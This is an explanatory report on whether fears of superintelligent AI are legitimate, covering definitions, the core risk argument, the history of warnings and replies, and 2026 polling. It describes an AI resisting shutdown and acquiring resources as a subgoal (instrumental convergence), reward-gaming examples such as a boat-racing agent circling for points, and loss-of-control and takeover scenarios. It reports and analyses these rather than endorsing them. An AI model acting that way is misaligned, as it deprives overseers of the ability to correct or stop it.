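# The public debate over whether fears of superintelligent AI are legitimate

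## The claim in dispute and what would make it legitimate

The public debate over superintelligent AI is about whether machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future, and whether that possibility deserves attention now. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies building such machines, also signed it. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) finds this paradoxical. In this report, "the concerned" are people who think the risk is serious, and "the skeptics" are those who think it negligible, unproven or overrated. Neither camp is uniform, and some of their apparent disagreement comes from using the same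 words for different things.

### Superintelligence and AGI

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes his description of a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is not a superintelligence because it is far better than any human at only one thing.

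Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means an AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, puts AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. For superintelligence, it requires a system that reliably outdoes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Even such a machine would be, in the report's words, "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation set limits for any intelligence. Either side of the debate therefore overstates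 the idea when it describes a superintelligence as able to do anything.

Others define these terms differently. According to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its test. In American politics, AGI and superintelligence have merged into one concept. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar in September 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the bill, a machine that Genewein and colleagues would call AGI is already a superintelligence. Two people who expect exactly the same machines may therefore disagree about whether superintelligence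 is near or a long way off.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into three outcomes, each of which would need its own explanation.

Extinction means that no living human remains. A disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived, and some people plausibly would, because people live all over the globe and some depend much less than others on power grids and supply chains. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the last survivors. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a working civilisation. In disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose the ability to decide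 their own future. This requires no disaster. It could happen slowly, as governments and firms hand decisions to automated systems. Each handover might be sensible by itself, but together they amount to disempowerment only if nobody has a realistic way to take the decisions back.

Sienicki and Sienicki also split the probability of an existential outcome into two branches, which in simplified notation come to:

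P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means a civilisation-scale disaster related to AI, and Q is the chance that humanity still avoids all three permanent outcomes after one occurs. Suppose two people agree that the chance of such a disaster is 10 percent. One puts Q at 99 percent, so the first branch gives a 0.1 percent chance of a permanent outcome. The other puts Q at 50 percent and gets 5 percent, which is fifty times as high, even though the two have not disagreed about AI. Anyone who leaves out the second branch, which covers gradual disempowerment, is assuming that its probability is zero.

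Writers on both sides do not distinguish these outcomes clearly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from each side. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and criticises the focus on existential risk, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people concerned about existential risk, apparently used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential" to mean extinction, since most of the discussion is about that. This definition is simpler, but it leaves out permanent disempowerment, which is one of the outcomes that most worry people concerned about AI.

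Definitions of "catastrophic" also vary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts several million deaths as catastrophic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, with recovery still possible. The Covid-19 pandemic killed enough people to meet the first threshold but far too few to meet the second.

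The same looseness affects P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes it to mean extinction within, say, the next hundred years. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) included questions about two events, an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as an example, and extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the warnings reached a mass audience in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported one expert's estimate of the chance of extinction alongside a company head's estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly". The two estimates cover different outcomes, and the second could include ones from which humanity recovers.

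### Misuse and loss of control

People can do terrible harm by misusing an AI that works as intended. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons instead. The worry is that AI puts such knowledge within reach of small groups or individuals who could not have acquired it otherwise.

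Loss of control is a separate concern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report was written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. In what it calls the active form, AI systems must have the abilities to undermine control and a tendency to use them that way, and people must deploy the systems where they have the access and opportunity to do so. In the passive form, which is the slow delegation already described, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control over society wears away.

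The tendency to undermine control is usually attributed to misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment can arise because the makers rewarded the wrong thing. Brookings describes developers who wanted a program to win a boat-racing computer game but rewarded it for points, so it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. Misalignment can also arise when the makers rewarded the right thing but the program learned the wrong lesson. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither program was conscious or hostile, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the larger worry doesn't require either trait. These toy cases show that misalignment is real and easy to produce,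 but not whether it would persist in a far more capable system or matter on a larger scale.

Misuse and loss of control overlap slightly, since someone might deliberately instruct an AI to escape human control. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Making an AI perfectly obedient would remove most of the danger of losing control, but it would not stop a terrorist who owns one. The distinction also helps classify opinions. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes mass death from the misuse of AI as a real possibility, but extinction by a rogue superintelligence as unlikely. Someone with that view who was asked only whether AI might lead to mass death would sound like someone who fears superintelligence. Axios notes that press coverage often uses "doom" for both dangers, so readers have to check which one a warning is about.

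### The core argument

The dispute about superintelligence is mainly about loss of control, and the case for taking that danger seriously is fairly standard. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduced it to three claims: superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed; their goals, if they have them, will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe; and such systems would then very likely take over the future, quickly or by degrees. She outlined the case in order to list its gaps, so her outline is useful to both sides. Swoboda and colleagues, who defend the concern against some popular objections, argue along similar lines, starting with the difficulty of stating exactly what people want and ending with a machine that nobody can outwit. Five premises cover what these accounts have in common.

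1. Machines far more capable than people can be built, perhaps soon.
2. They may pursue goals that conflict with ours.
3. People may fail to notice, correct or stop them.
4. The result could be extinction or permanent disempowerment.
5. So the matter deserves serious attention now.

Grace's outline uses "likely" and "probably", while the five premises use the weaker "can" and "may". A skeptic who shows that some step is improbable has damaged the outline but has not refuted the weaker version. Likewise, successfully defending "may" does not support the belief that doom is nearly certain, though people on both sides switch between the two versions within a single conversation.

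The argument needs premises 2 and 3 together, because a machine with bad goals does limited harm if people can correct it in time. Passive loss of control fits this pairing less neatly, since people might hand over their future to systems that do just what each customer asked. Supporting premise 4 means explaining why the loss would be permanent, because a great disaster is not enough, for the reasons given above. Premise 5 is a judgement about what people ought to do, so facts about machines cannot establish it without some view of how much risk is tolerable and what else needs doing. The argument as a whole does not depend on superintelligence in the demanding sense used by Genewein and colleagues. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more limited systems could already be hard to control if people deployed them widely enough or connected them to important decisions.

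Premises 2 and 3 draw on two philosophical ideas that Bostrom (2012) formulated as theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine could have any amount of that skill and use all of it to count sand. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how often real developers would build such a machine. Bostrom adds that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence the goal one wants.

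Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi may place no value on its own existence, but it can't calculate more digits once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. The same is true if its goal is to cure a disease or maximise a firm's revenue, and in each case it also has reason to gain resources and keep its goals unchanged. Bostrom allows for exceptions. He claims that such intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

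The orthogonality thesis bears on premise 2 because it denies that enough intelligence would by itself make a machine benign. Instrumental convergence adds that even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might have reasons to act against people, because they control its off switch and use the same resources. If the machine acts on those reasons, it becomes harder to correct, which is premise 3. Neither thesis establishes whether actual AI systems have final goals of this kind or pursue them so single-mindedly.

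### Four meanings of "legitimate"

People who disagree about whether the fear of superintelligent AI is legitimate may be talking about the argument for it, the odds of it coming true, its place on the public agenda, or the people who voice it.

They may mean that the concern is coherent, in that its steps fit together and nothing in it is contradictory or physically impossible. This is a low standard, and many skeptics accept that the argument meets it. The Noema article says that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility". A large asteroid striking the Earth next week is also possible, so coherence alone is weak support for the fear. It does count against dismissing the idea as science fiction without further argument.

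More often the question is whether the danger is likely. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible and others find them implausible. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will deploy it. A claim about likelihood means little without a specified event and deadline. In *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), Marcus called the existential threat "overblown" and said he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not very concrete. That is a judgement about the evidence in mid-2023, and he could revise it without contradicting himself.

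A third meaning is that the concern deserves priority over other problems. Brookings grants that misalignment is a real and unsolved problem, and that building a superintelligence before solving it would be extremely risky. It still advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their effort on more urgent risks, arguing that resources are limited and general intelligence is remote. The argument that general intelligence is remote is now weaker. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By 2026 Genewein and colleagues could cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI had produced in a single batch, and a 500,000-line program that AI had translated into another programming language in under two weeks. Resources are still limited, however, so there is still a case for spending them on the harm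 AI already does through bias, fraud, disinformation and loss of privacy.

Priority also depends on what other people are already doing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited means, *the basic argument for ai safety* holds that even a 1 percent chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity might not survive demands urgent investigation. A reply on the same page objects that companies, governments and universities are already working on the problem, so it is not neglected, but does not dispute the 1 percent. One can accept that this work is under way and still think it inadequate, but the reply is a fair objection to the claim that the next dollar or researcher should go to AI safety.

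Finally, people may mean that those who voice the concern are credible. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Axios reports that many readers took this either for a blunder or for "fear marketing" ahead of the company's sale of shares to the public. Klainerman likewise suspects that some people in AI treat superintelligence both as a prize and as a story to frighten others with. There are interests on both sides of the debate and in different kinds of institution. Uuk, the second author of the paper that defends the concern against popular objections, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. Brookings, which wants the issue lower on the agenda, discloses that its donors include Meta, which develops AI. These interests don't make any of the first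 four premises true or false, but they matter when listeners can't check the premises and have to rely on someone's word, as they very largely do with a stated P(doom).

A person can consistently grant one of these claims and deny another. *ai might kill everyone*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 or 2 percent, which is extremely optimistic by the standards of that community. The author agrees with those who think extinction improbable, but also agrees with the concerned about priority, arguing that people should be doing much more than they do now whether the figure is 1 percent or 60. Even a small chance matters because the loss would be so large: 1 percent of eight billion people is an expected 80 million deaths. Axios makes a related comparison with flying, where almost nobody would accept a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Few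 would board at 1 percent either. The author also admits, "I don't really know much about AI." A reader may therefore set the estimate aside as a non-expert's guess and still find the reasoning about priority sound, because it was never meant to depend on the exact number.

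## How the dispute reached the public, and what the public thinks

Since the first electronic computers were built, some scientists have warned that machines might outthink people and take control, and others have responded to those warnings. For decades the debate stayed mostly in lectures, journals and books. It reached a mass audience in 2023 and became a prominent political issue in the United States in September 2026, when several polling organisations asked the public about it within a few weeks.

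### Warnings and replies from 1951 to 2009

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that once machines could think they would soon overtake human ability, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC radio talk the same year, he imagined people keeping such machines in their place by switching off the power at strategic moments. His critics mostly disputed whether a machine could think at all. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who debated Turing on the BBC in 1952, had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Jefferson may have been right about feeling, but whether a machine could take control depends on what it can do.

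Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), made the worry more precise in the journal Science in May 1960. He described a government that uses war games, won on points, to train a machine that will decide military policy. If the scoring differs from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Because the machine works faster than people can follow, they may notice too late to step in. Wiener concluded that anyone starting such a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

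Wiener cited a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, as evidence that machines can surpass their designers. Four months later, Samuel published a refutation in the same journal. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, and it has no will. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from these using the programmer's rules. Even a machine that built a better machine would do so because someone had told it how.

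This is a good reply to the idea of a machine that rebels, but Wiener had not relied on that idea. His war machine does exactly what its makers told it to do, and they told it the wrong thing. Samuel's subsidiary intentions are also close to what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence, since a machine could derive a harmful intermediate goal from a harmless instruction. Samuel's picture fits current AI less well than it fitted his own program, because developers now train systems on data instead of writing out their rules. In 2025 Brookings agreed with each man in part, describing AI models as tools that have no purposes of their own and do what people tell them, but warning that a superintelligent tool with a badly specified task could do enormous damage.

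I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, added the idea of runaway progress in 1965. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was hopeful, and called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the century. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Both dates passed without a superintelligence. The failed predictions are a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but they do not show what such a machine would do once built.

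In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine that intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all endanger humanity, because each might produce things that copy themselves. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both studied how people use technology, replied that Joy had projected advances in technology but treated society as fixed. They argued that governments, firms and the public respond to a technology as it develops and change its course. Their reply is an early form of the objection that people would stop a dangerous machine in time, which bears on premise 3 of the core argument.

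In 2008, Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of researchers to consider long-term AI futures. In 2009 the panel reported that it was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, but it still recommended more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems to reduce surprises.

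### From Hawking's warning to the call for a ban

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to general readers, helped by an example that Brookings retells. In it, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips ends up fighting the people who try to stop it. The same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned of machines that could out-invent human researchers and out-manipulate human leaders. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

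The best-known answer came from Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher. According to Brookings, he was reputed to have compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015. The comparison allows that the problem could arise but implies that nobody needs to work on it yet. Russell replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The two analogies differ on whether the work that would create the problem is already under way. Companies were already investing in general AI by 2015, which favours Russell's version, but Ng could still argue that general AI was so far off that early preparations would be wasted.

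In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" No large laboratory paused. The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction followed two months later. It was easier for company heads to sign than the letter, because it called for treating the risk as a global priority but not for any specific action. Some researchers replied that talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. Marcus signed the letter but not the statement, because he worried much more about careless development than about extinction.

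International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but by the Paris summit in February 2025 policymakers had moved away from existential risk. Brookings welcomed the shift.

The warnings then came with stronger demands. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt. Some people who also take the risk from AI seriously disagreed, including the philosopher William MacAskill, who objected that the book relied too heavily on the assumption of a sudden jump in ability. If progress is more gradual, he argued, people can learn from weaker systems and get help from them before anyone builds a stronger one.

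In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included AI scientists, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the demand was too vague to turn into policy. His objection has some force, since a law would need a definition of superintelligence and a safety test that regulators could apply before the system existed.

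### The events of September to November 2026

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a public message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and added that the company was trying its best.

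Coxon's time inside the companies put him in a good position to report how they behave, but it gave him less of an advantage in judging whether a future system would escape human control. Hubinger's figure is more specific than most estimates of P(doom) because it is for extinction within ten years, but it is still one person's judgement.

Within days of the warnings, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published a long essay that called on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, endorsed it. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, with mandatory safeguards and testing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed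 a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. He could accept every premise about the machines themselves, including that they are dangerous, and still think that an American slowdown would make things worse unless China slowed down too.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month, goes much further than what the companies proposed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics attacked its broad definition, and in November Reason magazine published an article titled *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The same month, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

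On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings could hurt the companies' defense, whatever the leaders' motives.

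### What Americans told pollsters

The first large poll after Coxon's resignation was run for the news outlet Politico by Public First, a London polling company. It questioned 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Landymore adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. About half of those polled thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

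On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38 percent of American adults were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a CBS poll from two weeks earlier, which asked about harm in general rather than survival and found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

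The fear looked much less common in an earlier poll. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. Only 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction.

| Poll | When | What the respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | released 30 September 2026 | very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
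| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | released 30 September 2026 | very concerned | 38% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | a significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
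| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | almost certain | 17% |

### Why "concerned", "moderate risk" and "likely" give different majorities

All of these figures could describe the same population. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity can reasonably say she is concerned, since few people would ignore a 5 percent chance of dying. She may well call the risk "moderate", which the poll didn't define with a number. But she would have to deny that extinction is "likely", because most people use that word to mean more probable than not. Her answers would match the majority in all three polls, even though the majority in the third seems to be on the opposite side from the first two.

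The choice of verb also affects what the answers mean. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than Jain's question about extinction itself, because a threat may come to nothing. Even the 17 percent in the Politico poll are hard to interpret, because someone who finds it almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity may mean only that it will have the power to do so. None of these questions, as the pollsters or news outlets report them, set a deadline.

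YouGov results from 2023 suggest how large such effects can be. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports an August survey in which 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans said that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. Also in 2023, YouGov found that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. The second set of figures is grouped by ideology rather than party, but the two overlap too much for that to explain a gap of over 30 points.

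Some headlines left out these distinctions. International Business Times reported the Quinnipiac finding as *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), although nearly half of that group was only somewhat concerned. Common Dreams reported the Politico finding as *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore's title described a majority as "terrified", although the largest group within that 63 percent had chosen the word "moderate".

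Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternatives that pollsters offer. In a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute (2025), taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proven that advanced AI is safe. Politico asked respondents to choose between a pause, on the grounds that AI is already "good enough", and continued development for the sake of its benefits, and 48 percent chose the pause while 31 percent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a halt and paid for its own poll, but its higher figure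 doesn't require biased sampling, because many people who would accept a pause if it were the only restraint on offer would rather have a slowdown.

### How the fear ranks against jobs and misuse

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call both highly important without saying which mattered more. The wording about control also covers much more than extinction, so someone who only wants a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis could agree with it.

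When polls ask people to choose between dangers from AI, superintelligence usually worries them less than the alternative. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm, which is the loss of control that the core argument describes. Some of the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival may therefore have had misuse in mind, because the question did not say whether the threat would come from the machines or from the people using them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters asked to choose between economic disruption and AI falling out of human control leaned towards economic disruption as the greater concern.

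Fear for jobs has also grown quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 percent of respondents expected progress in AI to mean fewer jobs, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also said that people relate to the *Terminator* films, in which robots try to wipe out humanity.

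Concern about AI drops most when voters have to rank it against every other political issue. Only 6 percent of voters in Jain's survey put it among their two most important issues. Over nine in ten of those who said AI was likely to cause extinction left it out of their top two, and the people who did so made up a quarter of all voters. Jain takes this to mean that almost nobody is very concerned, but there are other possible explanations. People may give the pollster an answer they have hardly thought about, expect the disaster to come after their lifetime, or doubt that their vote could prevent it. Theusch, for one, said there was nothing he could do to control it. The 6 percent may also be out of date, because the survey took place three months before the September warnings.

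### The political split since 2023

In 2023 fear of AI was not partisan, as the August figures for Democrats and Republicans show. It has since become so, at least on some questions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 this concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent.

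Liberals were not always more suspicious of AI than conservatives. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) cites a survey from late 2024 in which 56 percent of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans.

Opinion on the speed of AI development may have divided later, and in a different way. At the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll of late September, the figures were 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The gap had grown from 5 points to 22, mostly because the Republican share fell. Some Republicans may have followed Trump when he came out against a slowdown, but two polls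 by different organisations can't establish that, and differences in method probably account for part of the change. A YouGov poll for The Economist on 18–21 September also found a wide gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

The parties are closer on whether AI could destroy humanity. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of this, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. They differed more on what to do, with 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters in favour of a pause. Even among Trump voters, slightly more people wanted to pause than to continue, but the difference is within the subgroup's margin of error.

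Neither party has gained much from the issue. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. AI company leaders fare even worse, with 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents having little or no trust in them. Many Americans evidently think these leaders are sincere about the danger but do not trust them to deal with it.

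### Whether the warnings changed opinion

Americans were already uneasy about AI before September 2026. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the exact share at 63 percent. YouGov found 71 percent in May, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September, after the resignation, the essay and the president's reply. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, no higher than in March. These results show no clear jump in general distrust of AI after the September warnings. The warnings may still have changed how people think about extinction, which these questions did not cover.

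Longer-term polling also shows no steady rise in concern about AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the share of people who say AI worries them has fallen over three years, to about four in ten. Rutgers reports that half of Americans were worried in August 2026 and that the share who were angry had risen from 19 to 30 percent since late 2024.

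More people express concern when pollsters ask about superintelligence directly. In a CNN poll from September, summarised in The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026), three-quarters said the rapid growth of AI left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited. When asked about the possibility of AI eventually surpassing human intelligence, nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited. The second question is about premise 1 of the core argument, and a person could be worried about such a machine without expecting a catastrophe, for instance because it could do their job.

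### Outside the United States

The September warnings also reached Britain, where YouGov used its daily question on 10 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, to ask whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. This wording is stricter than Politico's because it excludes disasters that some people survive, but "realistic" could mean anything from possible to probable. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that concern has also been growing in Britain.

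Concern about AI varies by country, and Americans are among the most concerned. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Half of Americans said it did, tying with Italians for the highest share. The median across all the countries was 34 percent, and the share in South Korea was only 16 percent.

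## The most common objections and how they cluster

Pollsters seldom ask people who aren't worried about superintelligent AI for their reasons. The research group Rethink Priorities did so in 2023, after finding that 59 percent of the public agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction and 26 percent disagreed. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason, given by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other priorities were more important. Many of them named climate change. This is an objection to premise 5 of the core argument, and a person can raise it while accepting the other four premises.

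AI researchers object more to the claims about the machines. The best record of their reasons comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022 while a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and five came through recommendations. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it probably didn't attract mainly people who already cared about the subject. But very few people replied, and Gates thinks this skewed the sample towards friendly people.

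Gates put the standard arguments to each researcher and asked for a response. About three-quarters said at some point that AI able to do all current human jobs would eventually exist. Most of those who said it would never exist could not see current progress leading to it. Gates then proposed that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 97 researchers, 55 accepted this at some point and 40 never did. Common objections were that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that humans have conflicting goals too, and that companies would test systems before releasing them. Seventeen people were more concerned about misuse, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. These counts are rough, because one person sorted most of the answers and Gates skipped some questions when a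 researcher seemed uninterested.

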